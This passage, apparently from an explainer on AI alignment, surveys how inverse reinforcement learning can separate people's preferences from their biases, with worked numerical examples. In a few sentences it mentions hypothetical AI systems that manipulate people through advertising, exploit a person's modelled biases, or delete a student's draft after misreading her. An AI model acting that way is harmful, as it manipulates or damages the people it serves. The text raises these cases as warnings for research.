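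That constant matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. Thirty extra bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, make an explanation about a billion times less likely. If the shortest program that predicts the student runs a planner on a reward function, a degenerate pair would have to contain that whole program plus some extra code, and the prior could still favour the true pair by a wide margin. Physics may be similar. We could invent a "law" that produces the observed history of the universe from any starting point, but the shortest way to write it would probably include the real laws and the real starting point.

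To show that the prior favours the degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to claim that any reasonable account of a person's planner and reward function is much more complex than her policy. They state this as a conjecture and support it with evidence about human judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases must include how large each such effect is and which of her choices are mistakes. People disagree about that. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who heard an argument about a well-known puzzle of rational choice sometimes changed their minds about the rational answer.

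People's disagreement about what is irrational makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, because the best account of one person could still be short. The mirror image is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

The argument also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. If a language represented the true planner-reward pair with the single character "0" and needed pages for every other pair, the true pair would be by far the simplest. Changing the language changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both, take only short programs. They admit that they rely on intuition to judge how short, and researchers have no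 agreed definition of a reasonable language. Even so, changing the language is a weak way around the argument, because we would already have to know roughly what the true pair looks like to design a language that favours it.

Other measures of simplicity aren't much better at separating bias from preference. Counting running time as well as length may penalise the greedy pair, whose planner runs the whole policy each time it checks an action, but the indifferent planner runs the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would favour the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero, while limiting the complexity of the planner alone would favour the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair whose planner is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others could still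 meet that requirement.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't derive these from observation alone. They illustrate this with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, giving up the hand, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

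Alice may have called because she wants the money and thinks she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, and she is rational under both. If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. Human brains have no labelled variables, and even with the program we would have to assume that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it.

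In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, and most of us would agree about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions. We could give a robot some of these assumptions, for instance that people are usually close to optimal, or that everyone has the same known reward in certain tasks.

It also helps to assume that a person has the same planner and reward function in different environments. If the student's rewards depend only on outcomes, such as whether a paper is on time and how much free time she has, this assumption can rule out the greedy pair, because its reward function just lists whatever she did and would have to change with every new timetable. The indifferent planner can still fit her behaviour if it takes the environment as an input, like the planner in Shah and colleagues' work,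 since it can then return a different policy for each one. The mirror image fits equally well in any number of environments, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner never changes a prediction. To exclude it, the robot needs some information about which outcomes she prefers, such as that she would rather be on time than late.

### What econometricians assume

Economists are unusually explicit about what they assume when they infer preferences from choices. They usually want to infer the person's beliefs and discount factor too. Even in the student's two-state world, that means nine unknowns: four rewards, her beliefs about four transition probabilities, and one discount factor. Her behaviour provides only two numbers, the probability that she works in each state. Rawat and Rust describe several kinds of assumption that can supply the missing information.

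The most common assumption is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities. An economist can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. This is a strong assumption, and it rules out many of the biases a robot would need to learn about. A student who expects a six-week paper to take two weeks doesn't have rational expectations, nor does someone with an illusion of control.

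Another common assumption concerns an anchor action, one whose reward the economist already knows in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, this action was replacing the engine, and its cost was part of the model. If the anchor action has a reward of zero, then its value, in the economists' version of noisy rationality, depends only on what happens afterwards. Kang shows that the value V of each state must satisfy

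$$V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s') - \log \pi(a_s\mid s),$$

where a_s is the anchor action in state s. Everything here except V comes from observation or from the assumptions, and the equation has only one solution. The other actions' Q-values then follow from how often the person chooses them relative to the anchor, and the rewards follow from the Q-values.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit the person's behaviour perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour in a new environment. Both are right, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for a robot that helps people. When the robot holds the café door open or reminds the student to start earlier, it changes what happens next, so it needs predictions for an environment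 the person hasn't been in before.

A good anchor is therefore an assumption we have independent reason to believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any time. The study assumes that stopping gives zero reward and ends the process, so it can separate enjoyment of the current chapter from anticipation of the next. Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method, instead tries to learn how much of an action's appeal is immediate reward and how much is shaping. Kang finds that this works only under strict conditions, including rewards that don't depend on the action and deterministic transitions.

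Economists can identify the discount factor with an exclusion restriction, an assumption that something affects a person's future rewards but not her present ones. Suppose a noisily rational student with β = 1 buys plain cake 73% of the time when she sees it and chocolate cake 95% of the time. If having no cake has a value of 0, plain cake has a value of 1 to her and chocolate cake 3. On other days she can have cake only if she orders it the day before, using a form that is equally tedious for both kinds. She orders plain cake 48% of the time and chocolate cake 85% of the time.

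The log-odds that she orders equal the discounted value of the cake minus the tedium of the form. They are about −0.1 for plain cake and 1.7 for chocolate. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the tedium and leaves 1.8. Since the cakes differ in value by 2, she discounts tomorrow's cake to 0.9 of its full value.

The same method can reveal a bias. If the student also orders two days ahead, the robot can measure how much she discounts over two days. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, she values a cake tomorrow at half as much as one today, and a cake in two days at a third as much. If she discounts by a constant factor of a half per day, she values the cake in two days at a quarter as much. The robot can therefore tell hyperbolic from constant discounting, provided that the form is equally tedious in both cases, that she knows she'll get the cake, and that what she buys on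 the day shows what the cake is worth to her.

Economists can also infer beliefs from behaviour when they know the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. This is much closer to learning a bias than a preference, but it is possible only because the preference is so obvious.

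Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new environments are the same under every reward function that fits the data. A robot could safely act on those predictions without knowing which of these functions is correct, but only if its assumptions about the planner are right.

### Learning from several imperfect people

Another approach assumes less about the planner and more about how well the person does. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, suppose that several people pursue the same goal with different levels of skill. For each person, the robot receives an upper limit, ε, on how much value she loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which each person's loss is within her own limit.

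This excludes some of the degenerate explanations without requiring a formula for how people choose. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. Suppose the two-state student spends half her time in each state. The anti-greedy reward function would then have to give 0.5 to working at six weeks, 0.5 to resting at four weeks, and nothing to what she actually does. Her average reward would be 0 when it could have been 0.5, so any ε below 0.5 rules out this reward function.

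The greedy reward function gives 0.5 to each thing the first student does. She loses nothing under it, so no limit on her loss can rule it out. But a second student who works in both states would lose 0.25 under it. If we know that the second student has the same goal and loses less than 0.25, we can rule out the greedy reward function too.

Adding people never enlarges the feasible set. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal person would have given, even if nobody in the data is close to optimal, provided that the people make different mistakes and their limits are tight. A limit is tight when a person's loss under the true reward function is close to her ε, so a reward function that makes her behaviour look even worse would exceed it. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which their error bound is as small as they like, while a noisy-rational method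 that gives each person her own β keeps making a substantial error.

Kim and colleagues' guarantees depend on having correct numerical limits on how far each person falls short of her goal. We can't infer these limits from behaviour, so someone has to choose them, which is a normative assumption. The guarantees depend just as much on people sharing a goal. That is reasonable for drivers who all want to reach the same address safely, but less reasonable for an assistant whose users want different things. Even with correct limits, the set of possible reward functions always includes one that gives every action the same reward, since nobody can do badly under it, so Kim and colleagues need extra criteria to avoid choosing it.

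### When there is no single preference to find

All of these methods assume that the person has a true reward function, and CIRL assumes that she knows it. Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists cases that make this doubtful. People put off tasks they would rather get on with. Some are prejudiced and wish they weren't. An addict may want to remain an addict, although if she had never become addicted, she would have wanted never to start.

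The student's cake raises the same problem. Suppose that when asked in the morning, she always says she doesn't want cake at lunch, then buys it anyway. The robot can treat what she says (her stated preference) as her true preference and the purchase as a lapse. Or it can treat what she buys (her revealed preference) as her true preference and her morning answer as what she thinks she ought to say. Armstrong argues that nothing in CIRL favours either reading. The choice depends on the robot's model of human rationality, which is already wrong if it assumes that she knows what she wants. The calculation with the order form relied on the second reading, that what she buys on the day shows what she really wants.

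More behaviour can help a little. If Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, the robot has some reason to think she doesn't want to be tempted. But she might take that route because she enjoys the walk, and asking her would give the robot only another stated preference.

Armstrong suggests letting the person decide what counts as a bias. A robot would start from her revealed preferences and correct them using her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her preferences and how she makes decisions. For example, the robot would treat the effect of worry on her choices as a bias only if she wishes that worry didn't affect them.

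Meta-preferences can conflict too. Armstrong retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress says there is also cherry. Most people would agree that an option they don't take shouldn't affect their choice between the others. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks the same rule, and most people would approve. To get both cases right, the robot needs a further level of preferences about when the rule applies. Armstrong acknowledges that people know their meta-preferences imperfectly, and that a robot could influence their answers by choosing which questions to ask.

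A robot can change what people do as well as what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. People might have bought the products because they wanted them or because the advertisements overrode their real preferences, and the purchases are consistent with both explanations. A system that assumes the first explanation will classify its advertising as helpful.

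In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a robot with unlimited computing power and a complete table of how a person would act after any series of observations. Even then, he considers it a wide-open problem how the robot could find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. In ordinary machine learning, a model is better if it predicts more accurately, but a perfect prediction of a student who hands in papers late includes the late papers. To help her do better, the robot has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to correct, and predictive accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Christiano therefore regards the model of people's mistakes as the central part of the problem. He thinks cognitive science might eventually provide one but is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

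He is more optimistic about narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. It may be feasible to infer what a driver wants from a trip, because most drivers want to arrive quickly and safely and would agree that a wrong turn was a mistake. He doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city.

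## Fitting a known family of biases to each person

The most direct way to allow for people's biases is to list them in advance. A designer writes down a family of planners with a few adjustable parameters, such as how steeply a person discounts the future or how many steps ahead she looks. The robot then infers her parameters and her reward function together. If b stands for the bias parameters and r for the reward function, Bayes' rule gives

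$$P(r,b\mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions}\mid r,b)\,P(r)\,P(b).$$

The robot computes the probability of her actions by running each planner in the family on each candidate reward function. P(r) and P(b) are the robot's beliefs before it has seen her act.

Suppose the robot watching the walker at the fork considers two planners, one that sees all the way to the café and one that looks only two steps ahead. As before, either the café is worth 10 and the bakery 6, or the other way round. The robot starts with equal probability on all four combinations of planner and values, with β at 1. When the walker turns left, a robot that considered only the far-sighted planner would be 90% sure that she prefers the bakery. This robot is only 64% sure, because a short-sighted person who prefers the café would have turned left too. After ten left turns, it is still only 67% sure.

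Then one morning she is one step away from both a bakery and a café, and she picks the café. Short sight makes no difference at that distance, so the robot becomes 96% sure that she prefers the café, and it concludes that she is short-sighted. A robot that considered only the far-sighted planner would by now be so certain she prefers the bakery that it would attribute her choice to chance.

The family supplies the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say the robot needs. For instance, neither of these planners minimises reward, so the robot never considers that the person might have the opposite reward function and be trying to minimise it.

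### One β for each person

The smallest useful family has a single parameter, the β of the noisy-rational formula. Researchers have often set β to 1 without comment, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues instead fitted a separate β to demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway along its route. They did so because someone may find it hard to steer a robot but easy to say which of two routes looks better.

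To do this, they gave the person a reward function that the robot also knew, asked for feedback, and chose the β that made her responses most likely. They used four such reward functions, with five responses to each. The robot then used the fitted β to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses. On simulated grids, it did about as well as a robot that knew the true β. When the person was very noisy, it did much better than a robot that assumed a β of 1.

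Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, her true reward function is among the best explanations of what she does, whatever β the robot assumes. But the probability of a mistake under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side. They also found that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations when β is low and less when it is high, so the feedback the robot should ask for depends on β.

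A fitted β helped even when the simulated people had systematic biases instead of random noise. But it can help only by changing how much the robot learns from each action, because the formula always makes the best action the most likely one. With β at 1, the robot needed only five late starts to conclude that the student who starts every paper late doesn't care about deadlines, and with β at 0.1 it needs fifty. If the robot fitted β to papers she is known to care about, all of which she starts late, the best-fitting β would be 0, and the robot would learn nothing from when she starts her work.

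### One β for each aspect of a task

A single β also can't describe someone who takes care over one part of a task and neglects another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each aspect of the task its own β. Their example is a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table by guiding it with her hands. She keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but she passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps she doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps she had too much else to think about. If φ_i(τ) measures aspect i of a path τ, and θ_i is how much she cares about that aspect, the probability of the path is

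$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\varphi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

Since β_i and θ_i appear only as a product, the formula predicts the same paths whether she doesn't care about the laptop or cares but isn't paying attention. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these cases.

The robot therefore asks the person for new demonstrations. To decide which aspect to ask about, it first measures how much each aspect varies between demonstrations, because people tend to hold steady whatever they are attending to. It simulates demonstrators who attend to an aspect and others who ignore it to learn how much variation to expect. After a language model removes aspects that a typical person wouldn't care about in this task, such as the distance to a fork on the table, the robot works out which set of neglected aspects would best explain the variation. It then tells the person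 which aspect it is unsure about. When it infers the reward function, it uses a low β for the laptop in the old demonstrations and a high one in the new.

In simulation, the person gave ten demonstrations and then up to five more. When she had neglected one aspect, the robot usually recovered her reward function faster than robots that asked about aspects at random, and it performed almost as well as a robot that knew what she had neglected. The advantage varied more when she had neglected two aspects.

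Merker and colleagues also had twelve people teach a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected aspect, the new demonstrations improved its reward function by an average of 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward function got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people the path it would take. Much of the benefit came from the separate βs. Without them, the reward function got worse by 0.017 even when the robot named the neglected aspect. When the researchers used separate βs in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant.

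People responded to the explanation, since most said they had emphasised the aspect the robot named. But the explanation didn't measurably reduce their workload, and as many people preferred seeing the robot's path as preferred the explanation. The researchers had told everyone beforehand what to care about, and the robot always named the right aspect, so the study didn't test whether a robot can discover what real people neglect.

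Demonstrations can also vary little when the person's judgement is poor. Someone who misjudges the arm's reach may carry the cup too close to the laptop by the same amount every time, and the robot would infer that she wants that distance.

### Temptation and false beliefs

The family can represent errors that recur in the same direction only if it changes the model of how the person plans. Evans and colleagues built an early family of this kind in 2015. Each person in it has a utility for each restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a discounting strength k, a noise level and a type. The type determines whether she discounts and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. The robot starts with uniform priors over limited ranges, tries every combination on a grid of values, and computes how probable each one makes the observed route.

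Suppose Alice passes up a doughnut shop two steps away and sets out for a café five steps away. Three steps along, she reaches a second, identical doughnut shop and goes in. Under the hyperbolic formula with k at 1 and no noise, she set out because a sixth of the café's value was more than a third of a doughnut's. She gave in because an immediate doughnut was worth more than a third of the café's value. The café is therefore worth between two and three times as much to her as a doughnut. If she is more impatient, with k at 2, it is worth between 2.2 and 5 times as much. Her route gives the robot information about her tastes and her impatience together, and an estimate of one is of little use without an estimate of the other.

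Beth's detour has more explanations, especially if it also leads towards a closed noodle shop. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, she may want noodles and not know the shop is closed, or her choice may be noise. The robot keeps all three possibilities open. The route suggests that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but reveals nothing about whether she likes them if she knew it was closed.

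Evans and colleagues also considered a person who ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and must treat the café trip as noise. Their model, which includes temptation, gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and a higher one if its prior made very noisy behaviour less likely.

They also compared the model with people's own judgements. In one experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route, along with two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and rated several explanations. The participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above a desire for variety or a liking for long walks. The experiment shows that the family contains explanations people find natural, but it can't show that those explanations are true, since Alice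 and Beth are only paths on a grid.

A robot that knows the right kind of bias may still be unable to find the reward function. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount hyperbolically, or in other non-exponential ways, IRL generally can't learn enough about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy. A robot that uses such a family of biases still depends on its priors, or on other information about what the person wants.

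People can also be wrong about what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred these beliefs from behaviour, given the person's reward function. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, inferred the beliefs and the reward function together from people's ratings of a robot. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it would get stuck on the hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the room. If the robot assumes she does know, it will look for something else she disliked.

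In Gong and Zhang's model, the person works out what to expect from the robot, given what she wants and how she thinks its actions work. She then rates the robot by how closely it matches that expectation. The method starts with separate priors over her reward weights and her beliefs about each action, and adjusts both to fit her ratings.

They tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with one good corner and one bad one. Some simulated raters believed the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped. When such a rater wants the robot to go up, she approves when it chooses "down". If the robot assumes she understands its actions, it concludes she wants it to go down. Two methods that made this assumption learned rewards pointing the opposite way from the true ones. Gong and Zhang's method recovered the right pattern of rewards, and its estimate of the raters' beliefs was close to the truth.

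They also asked people online to rate a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can carry an umbrella, but it may then spill the coffee. Twelve people rated a humanoid robot and another twelve rated a mobile robot. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but the people who rated it expected more spills than the other group did. They also said they cared more about the robot getting wet. The method inferred both differences from the ratings. A version that assumed people had correct beliefs about spilling got the preference backwards, concluding that people cared less about the humanoid getting wet. The groups were small, and the evidence for the true preference is what people said they cared about, but the same reversal appeared in simulation.

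Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule out this approach, because that result concerns a person whose way of reasoning is unknown. In this approach, the designer specifies how the person turns her wants and beliefs into ratings, so only the wants and beliefs are left to infer. This is a fair reply, but it relies on the designer to make the normative assumption. Gong and Zhang also accept that different combinations of wants and beliefs can produce the same ratings, and they use their priors to choose between them.

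### Limited thinking and limited memory

The walker who looks two steps ahead makes mistakes because she stops planning too soon, not because she chooses at random. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) turns this idea into a family of planners. It models a person as running a step-by-step planning algorithm and stopping after some number of steps, called her inference budget. The robot infers this budget together with her goal. Someone with a small budget can choose perfectly when the best option is close by and badly when finding it takes a long calculation, whereas the usual noise model adds the same amount of noise everywhere.

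Jacob and colleagues used the method to infer destinations from routes and intended meanings from what people said, and to predict moves in human chess games. It matched or outperformed noisy-rational models in all three tasks. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill and with task difficulty, which is some evidence that they capture a real difference between people.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, study limited memory instead. Someone who has lost her phone may look in odd places because she has forgotten where she last used it. Her choices make sense given what she remembers, so a robot that could estimate her memory would understand them.

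In this model, the person can't see the whole state of the world and relies on a record of what she has observed and done. At each step, a random process may corrupt any part of this record. Because old memories can change, she applies Bayes' rule to the whole record again each time to form a belief about the world. She then chooses an action by a noisy-rational rule based on that belief. If she loses an observation, she also loses whatever she had concluded from it.

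Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-shaped maze, a classic test of working memory. The simulated person starts in a hallway. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and she earns a reward for going to whichever arm at the top has the same object. The reward is larger if she arrives sooner, and the wrong arm gives no reward. She sees only the squares around her, so she has to look in the room and then remember what she saw. Her forgetting rate is the chance, at every step, that each of her stored sightings of the object vanishes.

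The forgetting rate has a large effect on her behaviour:

- At 0, she takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the right arm.
- At 0.4, she stays near the room to collect several sightings. One sighting has only a 22% chance of surviving three rounds of forgetting. If she makes four on successive steps, the chance that at least one remains three rounds after the latest is about 40%.
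- At 0.7, she sets off, forgets what she saw, and goes back to check before choosing an arm.
- At 1, she doesn't bother to look and picks an arm at random.

These simulated people allow for their own forgetfulness, much as Beth allows for temptation. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a good policy for each forgetting rate, so someone who forgets quickly has also learned to look again. The family doesn't include people who overestimate their memory and would walk confidently to the wrong arm.

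The robot has to infer the forgetting rate, which stays fixed, and the contents of the person's memory, which keep changing. The number of possible memories grows too quickly for the robot to consider them all, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, a method that works with a sample of weighted guesses. It has a set of candidate forgetting rates and, for each candidate, a set of imagined memories. Each time the person acts, the robot updates them as follows:

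1. It adds the person's latest observation to every imagined memory and randomly removes sightings at the candidate's forgetting rate.
2. It works out what a person with each imagined memory would believe about the maze.
3. It finds the probability that a person with that belief and that forgetting rate would take the action it has just seen.
4. It multiplies the weight of each imagined memory by this probability. It multiplies the weight of each candidate rate by the average probability across that candidate's memories, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

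Suppose the robot is considering forgetting rates of 0.1 and 0.7, and the person turns back just before the arms. She still remembers the ball in 80% of the memories the robot imagines for the lower rate and 10% of those for the higher rate. If someone who remembers turns back 2% of the time and someone who has forgotten does so 80% of the time, the probability of turning back is about 18% under the lower rate and 72% under the higher one. A robot that began with even odds is now 80% sure of the higher rate. It has also learned about her current memory, because even if her forgetting rate is only 0.1, there is now a 91% chance that she has forgotten the ball.

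Zhu and colleagues ran the filter on simulated people with forgetting rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. The average error fell by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78, and was about 0.009 after 100. When a person's true rate was 0.4, the robot's estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because people with different rates can act alike. When people acted very randomly, the robot learned more slowly and ended with a larger error.

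They then built an assistant that could stay silent, remind the person of something she had seen, or suggest an action. Reminders carried a small penalty and suggestions a larger one. The simulated person always believed a reminder but followed a suggestion only when she was uncertain what to do. The assistant estimated her memory with the particle filter and learned when to help through reinforcement learning. It rarely intervened for people with forgetting rates of 0.3 or below. It gave many more reminders to moderately forgetful people, often just before they had to choose an arm. It relied more on suggestions for people with rates of 0.9 or above, who would forget a reminder almost at once.

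In these experiments, the robot started with a correct account of how the maze worked, what form forgetting takes, and the person's goal, which was to reach the matching object. The simulated people also followed exactly the model that the robot used to interpret them. The results therefore show that a robot can quickly estimate one bias when the preference is already known, as it was in the tennis study, but not that it could learn both at once.

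### Learning from rejected advice

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), an assistant infers a person's preferences and biases together while helping her. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant starts with no earlier observations of her. It suggests an action, she decides what to do, and it learns from her response.

Their model of the person has two stages. She first picks the best action she can think of, using the noisy-rational rule. She then compares it with the suggestion, and the better the suggestion looks to her, the more likely she is to switch. Judging a suggestion is easier than thinking of one, so this second stage has a higher β. Her biases affect her choice because she judges both actions using her own distorted picture of the problem.

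In one experiment, the assistant helps a simulated person plan a day out by choosing among 100 attractions. Each person cares about certain topics and the price of admission. About half also have an anchoring bias, which makes them refuse to add anything more than 500 metres from their current route. If someone turns down a museum across town, the assistant can't tell whether she dislikes museums or won't consider a place that far away. If she then accepts a museum close to her route, distance becomes the more likely explanation. The assistant can suggest nearby places first and gradually extend the route across town.

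It chooses its advice by simulating the responses of many possible people, with preferences and biases drawn from its current beliefs. So a suggestion can be worth making partly because different people would react to it differently.

De Peuter and Kaski compared this assistant with several that first learned the person's preferences and then took over the planning. After 18 interactions, the people it advised had significantly better day trips than people using any of the others. The adviser compared less well early on because the person had to make every change herself. When the assistant could also change the plan directly, it beat the alternatives from the eighth interaction. Versions that assumed everyone had the anchoring bias, or that nobody did, fell significantly behind the standard adviser after 11 interactions. Until then, the bias didn't matter because there were enough good attractions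 nearby.

In a second experiment, simulated people managed stocks of three products and systematically over- or underestimated demand. They earned an average of 123.7 without help and 185.5 with advice, almost as much as the 187.6 earned by an automated system that knew their true reward function. An assistant that watched them for a while and then took over earned 165.6. Again, the adviser did better when it inferred the bias than when it assumed that everyone was optimistic, pessimistic or unbiased.

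De Peuter and Kaski found that the adviser estimated preferences somewhat more accurately than the other assistants, but they considered the difference too small to explain its success. They gave more credit to the person's freedom to ignore bad advice. That freedom protects her only if she recognises bad advice, and some biases could lead her to accept it. They also warned that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases.

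The simulated people came from the same model and distribution of biases that the assistant assumed, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the assumed family of biases is wrong. That could do harm in the day-trip problem, where the reward function covers topics and prices but not a dislike of walking. A person with a bad knee who turns down every distant attraction would look like someone with an anchoring bias. An assistant that can change the plan directly might then treat her refusal as a mistake and add a distant museum.

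*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that even correct advice can leave someone worse off. Suppose a person can turn left and earn 0.5, or turn right and reach a second junction, where turning right earns 1 and turning left loses 1. On her own, she turns left at the first junction, and she would choose at random at the second. The best plan is to turn right twice. But if an assistant recommends this plan and she follows only a quarter of its suggestions, her average falls from 0.5 to about 0.44, because she sometimes follows the first suggestion and not the second. The advice helps only if she follows more than half of the suggestions.

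Their assistant therefore estimates how likely the person is to follow a suggestion and what she will do if she doesn't. At each step it draws possible users from its current beliefs, finds the best suggestion for each, and updates its beliefs after seeing what she does. In one small grid world, when people followed at most 30% of suggestions, this assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the best action for the task, and it matched one that already knew the user. Dieckow and Murena tested errors in these estimates separately and found that assistance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often people would listen. In another test, users became less willing to listen over time, and the assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical moments.

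The users in these experiments were simulated walkers who were drawn to some landmarks and avoided others on the way to a target. The assistant's goal was to get them to the target, so it treated these attractions and aversions only as influences on their route. If a real user avoids a street because she dislikes it, and the reward function doesn't include that dislike, the assistant has no reason to respect it.

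### Biases outside the family

A robot that allows for some biases can still mistake others for preferences. Suppose the walker prefers the café but turns left at every junction out of habit. The robot from the start of this section accounts for short sight but not for habits. After ten left turns at the fork, it assigns a 67% probability to her preferring the bakery. She then turns left at the place where both shops are one step away, with the bakery on the left, and the robot raises that probability to 99%. The same test revealed the short-sighted walker's preference, but it misleads the robot here because it relies on short sight being her only possible bias.

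If the café were on the left instead, she would go there, and the robot would have evidence against its conclusion. But it has only two preferences and two planners, so it would have to treat some of her choices as noise. A designer who noticed that all four combinations fitted badly could add a habit of turning left to the family. Each added bias also gives the robot another way to explain the same behaviour, as short sight did when it cut the robot's confidence from 90% to 64% after a single turn. The robot then needs more varied observations or better information about which biases people are likely to have. Researchers could try to learn the probability of each bias from other people's behaviour instead of setting it by hand.

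## Learning a person's whole way of planning from data

A designer who lists biases in advance will leave some out and may pick the wrong one. Suppose a robot assumes that the student with the late papers discounts the future hyperbolically, when she actually underestimates the work. When she writes through the night, the robot might infer that she enjoys this for its own sake, as Shah and colleagues point out. It could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

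A 2019 study tried using a neural network as the planner, without a list of biases. The network takes a map of the world and a reward function as inputs and outputs a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. If she has a bias, the network should learn it, and the robot can then look for the reward function that makes the network reproduce her behaviour.

### Three assumptions

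Behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward function, so Shah and colleagues had to assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments (their Assumption 1). This stops the robot from inferring a different planner for every task. The assumption is hard to state exactly, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for each environment, and Shah told Filan that he couldn't write down a formal version. In the code, they used one network for all the tasks and relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions.

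The assumption is strong, since people may have different shortcuts for different kinds of task. Someone who always misjudges how long a paper will take may know exactly how long dinner will take. It is also too weak on its own, because a planner that minimises the opposite of the true reward works equally well in every environment. The team therefore added one of two further assumptions:

- Assumption 2a is that the person is close to optimal.
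- Assumption 2b is that the robot knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

Filan suggested arranging the second by paying people in lottery tickets, a method borrowed from economics experiments. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. This works only for people who judge probabilities correctly, so it would be a poor way to study overconfidence.

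### A network that can plan

For the planner, the team used a value iteration network, a design that Tamar, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). Value iteration is a standard way of solving the Bellman equation. It starts by giving every square a value of zero, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to all the squares. After one round, the café's square has a nonzero value. After two, the squares next to it have a discounted share of that value, and so on outwards until the values settle.

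On a grid, each round has two steps. The first computes a weighted sum of the rewards and values of the surrounding squares for every action, and the second keeps the largest sum. Image-recognition networks already contain both operations, under the names convolution and max-pooling. In the notation of *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), round k is

$$Q_{s,a}^{(k)} = \sum_{\delta}\Big(P^{R}_{a,\delta}\,\widehat R_{s+\delta} + P^{V}_{a,\delta}\,V^{(k-1)}_{s+\delta}\Big), \qquad V^{(k)}_s = \max_a Q^{(k)}_{s,a},$$

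where s + δ runs over the square s and its neighbours, and R̂ is a map of rewards that the network computes from its input. The weights P^R and P^V do the work of the discount factor and the transition probabilities. The network learns them from data.

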